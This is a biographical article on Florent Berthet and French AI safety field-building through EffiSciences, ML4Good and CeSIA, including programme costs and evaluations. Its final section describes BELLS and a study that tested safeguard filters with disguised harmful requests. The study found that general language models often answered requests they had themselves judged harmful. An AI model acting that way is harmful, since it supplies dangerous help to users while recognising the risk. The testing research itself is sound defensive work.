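# Florent Berthet and the building of an AI safety community in France

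## Florent Berthet's career and views on what a community needs

Florent Berthet is a Lyon-based organiser in the French effective altruism and AI safety communities. Berthet co-founded the association Altruisme Efficace France (EA France) and later directed EffiSciences, a non-profit that encourages students and researchers to work on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. When EffiSciences set up the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris in 2024, Berthet became the centre's first head of operations.

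AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical work, such as testing whether a model's safeguards hold up, and political work, such as drafting rules for the companies that build the models. Field-building means bringing people, training, jobs, money and institutions into a young field. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* traces the movement's roots to older moral philosophy, including Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence and Morality", though its central organisations date only from the 2000s and 2010s. Berthet came to AI safety through this movement, as did many of the people who first worried about advanced AI.

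### Career

Berthet co-founded EA France and, by autumn 2018, a small consultancy called Good Growth. Public sources name other people as founders of CEEALAR, EffiSciences and CeSIA. According to his biography in CEEALAR's *Our Team*, he also founded and directed an alternative school in Lyon and taught entrepreneurship to engineering students for three years, but the biography gives no dates for either.

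EA France existed by the autumn of 2018, when Berthet signed a forum post as its co-founder. Laura Green, another co-founder, ran the association as executive director. Berthet also "co-founded and ran" it, according to a 2024 funding application on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects. It is unclear how the two divided the work or who led the association when. On the French job board makesense, the association states that its purpose is to help people who want to do as much good as possible, make it easier for them to coordinate and encourage them to get involved. Its later work includes a project to translate EA writing into French and a 2025 summit in Paris, both listed in the EA Forum's *Effective altruism in French*. Other people signed the posts about that work, and nothing links Berthet to either project.

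Berthet has a looser connection with the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR) in Blackpool, in the north of England. Greg Colbourn founded it in 2018 as the "EA Hotel", according to CEEALAR. Its managers later dropped the word "hotel", mainly because it made a charity sound like a business. CEEALAR gives people free or subsidised board and lodging, and sometimes a stipend, while they study, do research or work on charitable projects. Berthet is one of its five advisers, but not a trustee or manager. In the summer of 2022, Berthet posted its advertisement for an operations manager, whose duties included fire safety, dealing with contractors and cooking vegan meals about twice a week. The advertisement uses "we" throughout, so Berthet may have been more involved in the daily work then than the title of adviser suggests.

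EffiSciences was founded in January 2022. Its co-founders include Siméon Campos, whom CeSIA credits in its launch announcement, and Jérémy Andréoletti. On his Manifund profile, Berthet says he co-founded EA France but lists himself only as director at EffiSciences. The date of his appointment is not public, but by June 2023 he and two others had written EffiSciences' report on training and recruitment.

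The 2024 application lists Berthet as CeSIA's head of operations and still executive director of EffiSciences, its parent body. Berthet was therefore part of the starting team and presumably helped decide to create the centre, but CeSIA's announcement gives the title of co-founder to Alexandre Variengien, the first head of research. Head of operations is the most recent post that these sources document for Berthet. CeSIA was recruiting three people in spring 2026, but its notice, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026), doesn't list current staff, so it is unclear whether Berthet still holds the job.

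### The bottlenecks study of 2018

Berthet's fullest statement on what a community lacks is *Bottlenecks and Solutions for the X-Risk Ecosystem*, which he wrote with Oliver Bramford, a freelance digital marketing consultant. They asked why a field with willing people and plenty of money was not getting more done. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and AI safety was one part of the field they looked at. The post summarises a longer report and appeared on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, where a round-up of October's research linked to it on 3 November 2018.

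The two authors did the work as volunteers, with strategic advice from Konrad Seifert and Max Stauffer, the co-founders of EA Geneva. They reviewed the literature and interviewed more than 20 people. Some interviewees worked at the field's best-known institutions: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Others led independent projects or were still trying to enter the field.

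Readers can check very little of this. Berthet and Bramford kept the interviews anonymous and found few numbers in the literature, so the recommendations rest on their own reading of conversations that they mostly could not cite. Readers cannot tell how many interviewees named a given problem, or whether the outsiders disagreed with the institute staff. Berthet and Bramford acknowledged these limits, saying they expected their general conclusions to hold but were "very confident" that they had missed subtleties.

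They set out four areas for improvement, most urgent first:

1. the supply of senior staff;
2. the supply of projects with a high positive expected value;
3. the translation of research into policy;
4. the supply of junior staff.

Expected value here means the average of a project's possible results, each weighted by its probability. A project that might do serious damage can have a negative expected value even if it would probably turn out well, which is one reason funders in this field hesitate to fund newcomers.

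Berthet and Bramford argued that recruiting junior people without adding senior ones would leave the juniors with nobody to direct them. In 2018, the people who could supervise them were also doing research, recruiting, writing grant proposals and talking to policymakers. Berthet and Bramford attributed the shortage of senior people to the field's low prestige. An established machine-learning researcher could earn a high salary in industry, and moving into AI safety looked like a career risk. Excellent research would raise the field's standing, but it required senior researchers, which they called a chicken-and-egg problem. They thought that weak credibility was perhaps the greatest threat to the whole effort.

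They argued that large organisations had money but could not find people, while small projects and individuals could not get funding. Evaluating a small project takes a funder a lot of time relative to the size of the grant, so funders relied on personal trust. This favoured people who had been around longest, and good newcomers systematically lost out. There were many public lists of project ideas, but no one matched them with people able to carry them out. They also feared that as more authoritative voices joined the debate on AI, the safety community's voice "could get drowned out". They wanted some people to start building relationships with policymakers at once, even before the field had clear recommendations to offer.

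They proposed two projects as remedies, each lasting a year. One would help leading organisations with recruitment, branding and partnerships, so that they could find and keep people who already had the skills and motivation. The other would produce guidelines on what makes a project valuable, a central database of ideas, and a trained team to help projects start. Later, an online platform would let teams score their own proposals. Self-scoring looks like the weakest part of the plan, because applicants who want money have an incentive to score themselves highly, and the funder would still have to work out whom to believe.

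The authors also had a stake in the answer, which they disclosed in the post. With three colleagues, they had set up Good Growth to carry out the recommendations, and they asked donors to pay for the next steps. This does not count against the diagnosis, but it is a reason for some caution about the remedy, because both authors sell professional services and had concluded that the field should buy such services.

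They suspected that, given suitable resources, senior talent would remain the main bottleneck for no more than three years, until about 2021. In 2024, CeSIA's application on Manifund still described a shortage of policy candidates who both knew the subject and had connections. One French organisation's shortage cannot refute a conditional forecast about a whole field, but it fits the view that finding experienced people takes longer than expected.

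Berthet's own next steps did not follow the ranking either. EffiSciences put much of its effort into students, the group at the bottom of the 2018 list. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, described it as "a university student group" when recommending a grant of $9,600. This focus was consistent with the post, which had asked for continued work in all four areas. The post hardly considers another reason to start with juniors, which is that most of the senior people in ten years' time will come from among them.

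### What commenters objected

The most searching objection under the post concerned the phrase "senior talent". A commenter whom others in the thread called Eli pointed to Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Christiano knew machine learning, but so did the roughly 100 people who, by the commenter's count, finished doctorates in it each year. What set Christiano apart was an ability to think originally about the problem, and Eli had no idea how to recruit for that. A recruitment drive would therefore tend to select for whatever is easy to measure, such as credentials, and miss the quality that mattered. (The commenter's verb for this was "goodhart", after Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it.)

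Another commenter, who had screened candidates in financial trading and in AI research, was less worried. This commenter argued that so few people with doctoral-level experience had tried AI safety that it was too early to call the skills extremely rare. The commenter singled out the ability to turn a vague worry into a precise problem and the ability to be one's own harshest critic, and thought both show up fairly clearly in a person's past work and in conversation. Eli accepted that this commenter could probably spot them, but doubted that anyone could build a system that did it at scale. A third participant suggested that the two were talking about different people, one about good researchers and the other about the very few who open up a new field. That seems right, and it makes the objection less serious for the post. Even if ordinary recruitment will never reliably find another Christiano,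 it can supply competent supervisors and managers, whom the field also lacked.

In their post, Berthet and Bramford also required "exceptionally good judgement" of every senior hire, and commenters asked what that meant. One of the two authors replied that it required a nuanced understanding of EA ideas, practical foresight and an alertness to what could go wrong. The author added that the best test was to work with the person, since consistency of judgement is hard to assess in less than several months. But if the only good test takes months, even professional recruiters cannot speed up hiring much. And if candidates must already know EA ideas well, most experienced people outside the movement drop out at the first stage, although Berthet and Bramford had warned against favouring insiders.

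Another commenter asked who counts as an expert in existential risk. The author acknowledged that there was no definition, and that in practice people earned the label through their record of contributions and the approval of other experts. The same commenter thought the post was too gentle about funding. The commenter said that the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to small projects, had gone a year without giving much justification for its choices, and that most of the money had gone to projects a typical donor could have found. The commenter concluded that patching the trust network would not be enough, because the network itself was the problem. The post does not directly address this criticism. Its project database would have made ideas easier to find, but the same funders would still have made the final decision.

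The careers organisation 80,000 Hours seems to have reached a similar diagnosis. Peter, from the organisation, wrote in the same thread that it had begun headhunting for EA organisations on the advice of a professional from another industry.

### Berthet's own comments

Berthet has published little beyond this post. Berthet's EA Forum profile shows 15 comments, several of them only a question long. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, co-written with two others (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023), is Berthet's only post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research. Statements by EffiSciences or CeSIA do not show what Berthet personally thinks. The comments, written over several years, are too few to form a doctrine, but three of them contain an argument.

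The first answers a job-seeker who had spent a year applying to EA organisations without success. Berthet wanted employers to be completely open about how many people apply for each post, so that candidates do not overrate their chances. Berthet also wanted the community to fund more new organisations, help existing ones grow with experienced mentors, and build an online platform where people without an EA job could still work together. Finally, Berthet wanted it to stop dividing jobs into "EA" and "non-EA". Berthet saw a spectrum, and complained that the movement kept recommending the same 20 or so organisations. In a later reply, Berthet called the work of EA-branded organisations "only the tip of the iceberg".

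Publishing applicant numbers is easy and probably worth doing, though a total alone can mislead. Three hundred applicants of whom ten are qualified present less competition than fifty strong ones, and a large total may discourage capable candidates who lack confidence. People would learn more from the share of applicants who reach each stage. The call for new organisations is hard to reconcile with the 2018 study. If experienced leaders are the main shortage, each new organisation must take some from elsewhere. Starting new organisations works best when the founders are people whom existing employers have overlooked. The point about the spectrum is the strongest, because it widens the range of jobs people can count as useful without anyone having to create new ones. The drawback is that, without a short list of approved employers, each person has to make the hard judgement of how much good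 a job in a ministry or a company would do.

The second argument concerns dedication. Another forum user had urged the movement to encourage more of it, and Berthet replied that the debate rested on a false choice between "EA should stay fun" and "EA is a moral duty". A person can accept both, because the first is a claim about psychology and the second is a claim about philosophy. Berthet added that telling people to be more dedicated does little, just as it does with motivation. Dedication appears when the conditions are right, so a community should work on those conditions. Berthet described them using the popular diagram of *ikigai*, a Japanese word for what makes life worth living, in which four circles overlap: what a person loves, what the person is good at, what the world needs and what someone will pay for. A community can work on each circle in turn by reaching out to people who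 already enjoy the work, training those who lack a skill, looking for more ways to do good, and funding more projects.

This is sensible advice for an organiser, and it replaces moral appeals with practical tasks. But Berthet cited no research to support it. He asked whether anyone knew the science of dedication, and research could test his claim that commitment and well-being "tend to go hand in hand". Moral appeals may also do more than he allowed. They seldom make a bored employee keen, but they can persuade someone to change career, and effective altruism recruited many of its members that way. Findings about what motivates people also don't settle whether they have a demanding duty to help, since such a duty would apply even when the work was dull.

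The third argument is about the far future. Berthet disagreed with people who hold that if the economy grows 1% faster now, everything that comes after will be worth 1% more. He gave the example of von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that copy themselves and spread through the universe. Slightly faster growth today might bring their launch forward a little, but it would not make them 1% better. The value of the future would depend far more on whether and how such major events happen.

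A rough calculation supports this. Suppose civilisation grows for a century, reaches a ceiling and stays there for a billion years. If growth is 1% faster throughout, civilisation reaches the ceiling about a year early and gains about one extra year at that level, roughly a billionth of the total. If there were no ceiling, the head start would keep compounding, and the original claim would be much closer to the truth.

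The argument also depends on speed not affecting the outcome, which is less certain. Faster growth could bring dangerous technologies before governments are ready for them, or it could make societies richer and more stable, and so better able to cope. Either way, it would shift the probability of a long future, and a change of even one percentage point would matter many millions of times more than the extra year.

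## Recruiting and training students through EffiSciences and ML4Good

Before EffiSciences, France had no organised route into AI safety work. By June 2023 the organisation's events had reached about 700 students. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet described the method behind those events in three steps. Students first hear the arguments that AI could be dangerous (exposure), then learn enough machine learning to work on the problem (technical upskilling), and finally take an internship or start their own project (research). Nearly all of the first year's effort went into exposure and upskilling.

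Berthet's own contribution to this work is hard to isolate. In a 2023 funding request, EffiSciences credited Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, the head of its AI safety unit, with leading most of its AI projects. Ségerie also designed the ML4Good programme and led the Turing Seminar. The teaching was therefore mainly Ségerie's work, while Berthet directed the organisation and co-wrote its assessments of what had worked.

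### Talks, training days and hackathons

Talks reached more people than any other activity but retained the fewest. About 250 students heard an introduction to AI risk, adapted for beginners from talks by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, and about ten of them were still in contact in June 2023. Dana and colleagues judged the talks "not very successful" and blamed the lack of quick feedback between speaker and audience. They concluded that students seem to need one-to-one contact before they commit. Talks for senior academics, with speakers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, did lead to some collaborations, and universities that had hosted a talk were easier to approach again.

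The training day condensed the university course into one day, with less mathematics and many exercises. EffiSciences ran three for a total of 45 students and paid only about €100 for food. The team was optimistic about the format but gave no figure for how many students went further. The best argument for the format is probably that it helps select students for a ten-day course, since those who give up a whole day for the subject are more promising candidates.

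EffiSciences also ran two hackathons, events where teams work on a set technical problem. The first, in October 2022, drew about 150 students and focused on whether a model still works when new data differ from its training data. The second ran remotely for two months with the Collège de France and also served as coursework. Together they cost about €12,000 and led to three people whom the organisers counted as highly involved. Dana and colleagues thought they could have done "way better" with the time and money. If they did it again, they would hold a "thinkathon", where students discuss the risks instead of coding.

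The EffiSciences organisers were much happier with four weekend hackathons they hosted for Apart Research, which runs research contests. These suited students who already had some training and wanted to try research. EffiSciences only had to book a room. Its teams won three prizes, although nobody had finished and published a project by the time of the report.

### The Turing Seminar and its textbook

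In its first year the Turing Seminar ran three times, at ENS Ulm, at ENS Paris-Saclay and in the MVA, a master's programme at Paris-Saclay that trains many of France's AI researchers. Its ten two-hour sessions covered what current models can do, then the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and finally interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Forty students attended. Five wanted to train further, and two agreed to teach the course the following year.

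Dana and colleagues did not think the seminar was an efficient way to recruit, because many of the best students were looking for an internship in France and there were hardly any in AI safety. They kept the seminar because it gave them standing with the universities. That seems to have been a sound decision, because the seminar lasted. CeSIA took it over, kept it at ENS Ulm and the MVA, and in 2024 described it as the only accredited French course on the safety of general-purpose AI.

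Its material also grew into a free textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, by Grey, Ségerie and colleagues (2024). The idea behind it is that the work of writing a clear explanation is done once and saves time for every reader. The book has nine chapters and more than 600 pages. In a 2025 funding request on Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas* page, the team counted over 400 students in six months. About 250 a year came through ML4Good and about 100 through ENS Ulm and Saclay, with smaller groups elsewhere, including one at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver.

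Readers gave the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7, against a target of 4.5. These ratings reflect readers' opinions of the text, and no one seems to have tested what they learned. The book also depends heavily on Markov Grey, who was the project's only full-time member. The smallest budget in the request, €47,000 for six months, would have funded little more than that post and updates to four chapters.

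### Ten days at ML4Good

EffiSciences held the first ML4Good courses in a rented countryside lodge, with two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. In the first days, trainees coded for about seven hours a day. They began with the basics of PyTorch, a standard programming library for machine learning, and worked up to building a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch. They then learned the basics of interpretability and of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. The evenings were for summaries of an introductory AI safety reading course and talks by researchers. In the last days, readings and small projects replaced most of the coding.

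By 2024 the balance had shifted. Kieron Kretschmar attended a British course that March, at the CEEALAR house in Blackpool, and set down a typical day in *Experience Report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp*:

- **9.00 to 10.20:** a lecture, for example on transformers
- **10.30 to 12.00:** coding exercises, alone or in small teams
- **12.00 to 13.00:** a workshop, for example on forecasting
- **14.00 to 18.30:** group work, such as a literature review
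- **19.30 to 21.00:** presentations

The next British course, in September, ran until 7.30 each evening. According to *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report*, written by a software engineer who took part, trainees spent the final day and a half on projects they each chose. They also had individual career conversations and committed to specific steps to take after they got home.

Participants liked the courses and were fairly frank about the strain. One who attended in March 2024 wrote in *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* that many of the group, perhaps most, struggled emotionally during the ten days, often feeling that they did not belong. The participant also found the preparatory work too broad and too long for most people. Teachers collected feedback forms every day and spent an hour or more each evening deciding what to change.

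### Why the study groups failed

In November 2022 EffiSciences started the Lovelace programme, which consisted of four self-study groups of five students each. Most of the students had already taken part in ML4Good. They were meant to meet weekly, work on AI safety projects and hold one another accountable, so that they would need little mentoring.

The attempt failed. The groups that met online had trouble finding times and soon stopped meeting. Some members ran out of time or motivation once they were on their own. They could ask the organisers for help, but nobody did. Dana and colleagues advised anyone trying again to set a minimum amount of weekly reading and provide a mentor at least every three weeks.

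The organisers had more success with Friday meetings at ENS Ulm, where they gave a talk, led a discussion and then worked alongside whoever had come. They arranged the meetings themselves, so students only had to turn up. Attendance rose from a couple of people to about 15 in two months.

### What the courses cost per person

Dana and colleagues called ML4Good their best programme. The first two French courses had 36 participants at about €900 each, or about €32,400 in total. Sixteen became "highly involved", a label that covered further study, blogging and teaching as well as internships and policy work.

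| | Two ML4Good courses | Two EffiSciences hackathons |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 | about 150 |
| Total cost | €32,400 | about €12,000 |
| Cost per participant | €900 | €80 |
| Highly involved afterwards | 16 (44%) | 3 (2%) |
| Cost per highly involved person | about €2,000 | €4,000 |

EffiSciences also used a stricter measure, the counterfactual full-time equivalent. The team estimated how much more time each person would give to AI safety in the coming months because of the programme, then converted the total into full-time posts. The total for the two courses was 7.4, so each full-time equivalent cost about €4,400.

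Including staff time would raise these figures. Carolina Oliveira, who helped run ML4Good after it became independent, told Gergő Gaspar that a course for about 20 people costs around €30,000 on average, and that pay for teachers and assistants is the largest expense. At that rate, about €1,500 per participant, the first two courses would have cost €54,000, or about €7,300 per full-time equivalent, which is still small compared with a year's salary.

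The comparison with the hackathons also favours ML4Good more than it appears to. People who sign up for ten days in the countryside are already keen, while a hackathon draws in students who have never thought about the subject. Some of those students may have gone on to a course, and it is unclear whether the hackathon or the course was then credited. The hackathons had only three successes, so one more would have cut their cost per person from €4,000 to €3,000.

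The counterfactual part of the estimates is harder to judge, because the organisers made them themselves, soon after the events and without a comparison group. *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* shows the difficulty. The participant had taken an online AI safety course in early 2022 and lost heart, returned to the subject in 2023, probably because of ChatGPT, and was studying slowly in spare time before applying. The bootcamp plainly sped up this person's progress, but nobody can say whether it saved three months or a whole career, and the two answers would give very different scores.

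The unit is also loose. Across all its activities, EffiSciences counted 43 highly involved people doing the equivalent of 23 full-time jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the entire field at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, so EffiSciences, in its second year, would have added almost 6%. But the 23 included students teaching themselves, and the "coming months" had no stated end. The number is therefore a better measure of activity in mid-2023 than of how many people entered the profession.

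### Two pieces of advice, tested

Dana and colleagues advised other organisers to optimise for "a very small number of people". They argued that internships and doctoral places were so scarce that only exceptionally able or motivated students would get one, and that organisers could recognise those students in advance.

The first half of this is plausible, but there is evidence against the second. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, cites a senior researcher who looked back at 60 junior colleagues and rated both their early promise and how they turned out. On average the ratings hardly moved, yet the two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". One rater's memory proves little, but a commenter raised the same worry under Berthet's 2018 study about recruiting original thinkers. If organisers cannot pick out the best in advance,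 they should keep the cheap early stages wide, as the training day does for about €100, and see who comes back.

Their other claim was that starting people off matters at least as much as teaching them. Participants tend to agree. One who attended in Germany in 2024 wrote in *Reflections on ML4Good* that nobody becomes "even remotely competent" in ten days, though the course may set them on the way. The same participant kept asking for more technical content. A larger survey also offers some support. Asya, a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that 60% of 329 people working in or near the field of catastrophic risks named a programme it funded among the top four influences on their careers. Asya guesses that meeting others in person makes a career change feel like a real option. However, the survey covered only people who had stayed in the field or seemed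 likely to, and it came from the programmes' own funder.

The study groups are evidence against the claim. Most of their members had started at ML4Good, and several gave up within months. Dana and colleagues had kept the course to ten days partly because they assumed that study groups and hackathons would continue the training. The effect of the course seems to fade without follow-up, and Oliveira says there is still little beyond occasional meetups and news.

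### Too few internships and jobs

Training should lead to a job, but many students whom EffiSciences had trained could not find a first internship or research programme. In its 2023 request, EffiSciences named this as one of two ways the whole project might fail.

The team set out to create places itself. By June 2023 it had one research intern and wanted to open an internship programme and perhaps a laboratory in Paris. It later asked donors to pay for research posts, in-house or with ENS. It is unclear how many of these places ever existed. The founding of CeSIA in 2024 created some jobs, but only a handful compared with the number of students.

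ML4Good began by recruiting students and now also looks for people with work experience. Oliveira told Gaspar that professionals are easier to place, and that the board, which expects powerful AI soon, wants people who can contribute at once. The change moves the programme closer to what Berthet recommended in 2018, when he ranked senior staff as the more urgent need.

Jobs have multiplied since, but so have candidates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents by 2025. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed a year earlier. Fellowships are also hard to get into. Each one turns away hundreds of applicants, sometimes thousands, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026).

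### ML4Good as a separate organisation

ML4Good spread quickly. Alumni of the first course took it to Switzerland, and others organised one in Germany with EffiSciences' help. By late 2024 the course had run more than ten times, as far away as Brazil, and CeSIA announced that a dedicated organisation under Nia Gardner would take it over. Oliveira described 12 courses in one year, apparently 2025, run by two full-time staff and taught by contractors.

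The courses now last eight days and come in two tracks, one technical and one on governance and strategy. ML4Good (2026) advertised four courses for September and October 2026, one in Britain and three in France, after a spring season that included Canada and South Africa. The organisation is recruiting teachers for early 2027.

Funding has grown accordingly. Open Philanthropy's $9,600 grant to EffiSciences would not have covered the two hackathons, and Lightspeed Grants also supported EffiSciences. ML4Good received £114,504 (about $140,000) in January 2025, after an earlier grant in May 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025). According to Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, ML4Good then received a further £709,496 (about $955,000) over two years. That would pay for roughly 13 courses a year at €30,000 each. The European Union's Erasmus+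 programme has also paid for some courses.

Evidence of the courses' results is limited. ML4Good names places where former participants have gone, including the European Commission and the British government's AI safety institute, but does not say what number or share of participants went there. CeSIA mentioned scores above 9 out of 10 for willingness to recommend the course, but these only measure satisfaction. The most concrete result it gave is that participants in the July 2024 course in Brazil started or revived four AI safety groups in Latin America.

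This is normal for the field. Thomas-Walters audited 17 similar programmes, not including ML4Good, and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Thomas-Walters proposes following up applicants who narrowly missed a place. Selection is imprecise near the cut-off, so applicants just above and just below it should be similar, and a later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme.

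ML4Good could easily test its effect by comparing the people it admits with those it turns away after an interview. It gets 130 to 150 applications per course, interviews about 40 people and admits about 20. Twelve courses a year would give about 240 people in each group. If 25% of those admitted and 15% of those turned away were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. The interview is mostly about motivation, though, so the people turned away may have been less driven to begin with. The fairest comparison would include only people who were narrowly admitted or narrowly rejected. ML4Good would also have to ask employers whether they would otherwise have hired someone just as good, because a course that only changes who gets a job doesn't add anyone to the field.

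## Setting up and running CeSIA

In June 2023, Dana and colleagues wrote that EffiSciences would concentrate on research for the time being and hand over the last steps of its plan to others, "especially in promoting concrete measures in AI governance". Within a year, the same people were raising money for a centre that listed advocacy as its first mission.

The change was less abrupt than it looks. In the same report, the team planned to put more resources into AI governance, approach schools of political science and talk to journalists. The team did not explain how these plans fitted with leaving policy to other organisations.

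France had hardly any such organisations. *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a mid-2024 overview by someone working with the French government on AI, estimated that the country's AI safety community had about 20 people and named CeSIA as the only organisation with a strong focus on reducing the risks. A government committee on generative AI had just published recommendations that dismissed catastrophic risks and compared fear of AI to old fears of electricity and trains. Its members included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Arthur Mensch, a founder of the French AI company Mistral. France was about to host the next international AI summit. The overview argued that French officials were open to the safety argument, but that "barely anybody" had put it to them.

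This diagnosis is hopeful, but the same overview also gives reasons for a gloomier one. LeCun and Mensch were well-known sceptics who had heard the arguments, and Mistral had lobbied to remove the rules on general-purpose systems from the EU's AI Act. CeSIA's founders allowed for both possibilities. The first likely cause of failure they listed was resistance from policymakers and AI companies, for ideological or economic reasons.

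### The founding team and the first budget

CeSIA dates its start to March 2024 in its launch announcement but to May 2024 in its Manifund application. Perhaps the team started work in March and EffiSciences formally set up the centre in May, but neither text contains an explanation. At first CeSIA was not a legal entity and operated through EffiSciences until the team could register a separate non-profit.

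Ségerie became executive director and Berthet head of operations. Variengien, the head of research, had worked with the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and Conjecture. Manuel Bimich, the head of strategy, came from EffiSciences' AI unit, and Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was part-time scientific director. The team was still looking for a head of policy to lead the political side of its main new activity.

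The plan for the first 12 months came to $338,000:

- **Salaries:** $212,000 for five full-time and two part-time staff, or six full-time equivalents
- **Programmes:** $74,000, of which $50,000 was for research grants and internships and $24,000 for talks, round tables and workshops
- **General expenses:** $52,000 for offices, equipment, transport and computing

The team had already raised $150,000, which, according to the application, covered the salaries of the heads of research and policy and half the executive director's. Berthet's post was still unfunded. The figures are hard to reconcile, because $150,000 for two and a half posts would leave only $62,000 for the other three and a half. Either pay was very uneven or some of the money was for other costs.

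Little of Berthet's daily work at CeSIA is public, but one exchange about donations shows some of it. Nathan Metzger, a would-be donor, wrote that he had found it impossible to give through the Manifund project, which had a high minimum, a short deadline and very little visibility. Berthet pointed him to EffiSciences' donation page and promised to allocate the gift to CeSIA if a name appeared with it. If not, he asked Metzger to email him the amount and date. This arrangement is manageable with a few donors, but it depends on one person matching names to payments, which is a good reason to register a separate organisation early.

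### How the activities were meant to fit together

The application listed three missions: advocacy, technical research and field-building. By the time of the announcement, CeSIA had four, having split advocacy into policy work and public outreach.

The team expected each activity to help the others. Teaching would find and train capable people, some of whom would volunteer. Technical research would give the policy staff practical knowledge and give public bodies a reason to meet them. Public outreach would reach policymakers indirectly, through the worries of their families and colleagues. The team based this plan on the view that technical solutions would achieve little if politicians and the public did not understand the problem.

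CeSIA gave an unusual reason for doing research, writing that research could contribute by "creating new narratives" to present when discussing AI risks. A small group cannot compete with company laboratories, so it makes sense to pick questions that matter to policymakers. But a group with a message to spread may favour research likely to support it.

### Nanda's question and Berthet's answer

Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, commented under the Manifund application that advocacy, research and field-building seemed "very different things" for such a small and new organisation to attempt at once. He asked why the team had chosen this approach and how worried it was about being spread too thin.

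Berthet called this a "great point" and said CeSIA might have to narrow its work later. For now he thought it worthwhile to try several approaches, see which had the most impact and drop others if necessary. He favoured doing all of them because each seemed important for moving France towards more safety, they complemented one another, and more than 15 dedicated volunteers were helping.

Berthet said EffiSciences had done field-building for two years and knew how much staff time it needed, and that field-building also brought in volunteers. The research consisted of one project, BELLS, which a few technical people could run and keep small if money or staff ran short. On policy, the team had begun talking to public institutions about technical collaboration but had "yet to engage on advocacy per se", which would be the head of policy's job. Public outreach had about half a staff post and three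 or four volunteers, who were working with journalists, publishing a newsletter and posting on social media. Berthet expected to know more within weeks about what worked, and said the team could cut back if it felt overstretched.

The answer is frank about how little advocacy had started, but it gives no standard for deciding what to drop. A few weeks might be enough to tell whether people open a newsletter, but not whether it affects policy. Two of the reasons also conflict. If teaching supplies the volunteers and research helps the policy staff gain access, CeSIA cannot easily judge either one separately, and dropping one would weaken the rest. Volunteers also need managing, as EffiSciences had learned when its unsupervised study groups fell apart.

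| Activity | Berthet's position in 2024 | What CeSIA did later |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Worth keeping | Handed ML4Good to a separate organisation; kept the university course and textbook |
| Research | One project, small if necessary | Continued BELLS into 2026 |
| Policy | To begin with a head of policy | Made it the main work |
| Public outreach | Test, then perhaps scale back | Kept it; advertised for someone to run communications in 2026 |

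CeSIA therefore kept nearly everything, and the one large activity it gave up was successful enough to continue independently. The project it seems most likely to have abandoned is a side project on "constructability", the idea of building advanced AI from ordinary readable code instead of training it. CeSIA had called this very exploratory, and Ségerie's 2026 CV lists no publication on it after 2024.

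The organisation did narrow its focus, though, by organising itself around policy. Ségerie's CV lists three tracks, covering France, the European Union and international agreements. The team has not grown, with eight employees and three freelancers at the time of the announcement and seven people in 2026. Nanda's worry still applies, but the strain now comes from the number of governments and institutions that a small staff is trying to influence.

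### BELLS

Companies that offer a chatbot often put a separate filter around it to catch harmful requests and replies. BELLS (Benchmarks for the Evaluation of LLM Safeguards) tests these filters instead of the language model itself. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed three groups of tests. The first covers well-known failures, so that buyers can compare existing products. The second covers new kinds of failure, to see whether a filter can handle what its makers did not foresee. The third covers more complex systems, such as AI agents, for which no suitable filters existed yet.

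Berthet told Nanda that this research was "instrumental to policy outreach", because public institutions were interested in the team's tools and expertise. There are signs that it helped. The OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation of mostly rich countries, lists BELLS in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. CeSIA also reported close links with the LNE, the French testing laboratory that was helping to set up a national centre for AI evaluation. Since 2026 Ségerie has been part of a consortium that evaluates the risk of harmful manipulation for the EU's AI Office. But manipulation is a different subject from filters, and Ségerie's teaching and earlier work on EU rules may have helped him get that role as much as the benchmark did.

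The main results appeared in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Ségerie and Dorn, 2025), which compared five commercial filters with six general-purpose language models. According to CeSIA, outsiders had almost never tested such filters. The researchers simply asked the language models whether each request was harmful. They used 990 plain requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. All six general models ranked above all five specialised products. Some products recognised familiar tricks but missed harmful questions asked directly. The general models, however, often answered questions they had themselves classified as harmful.

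The title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods backed by more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. The ranking supports this less firmly than it seems to, because only the best general models were clearly ahead. The weakest general model's lead over the best filter was well within the margin of error, and that filter itself ran on an older general model. Mariaccia and colleagues tested only single text messages and had no access to the largest AI companies' internal filters.

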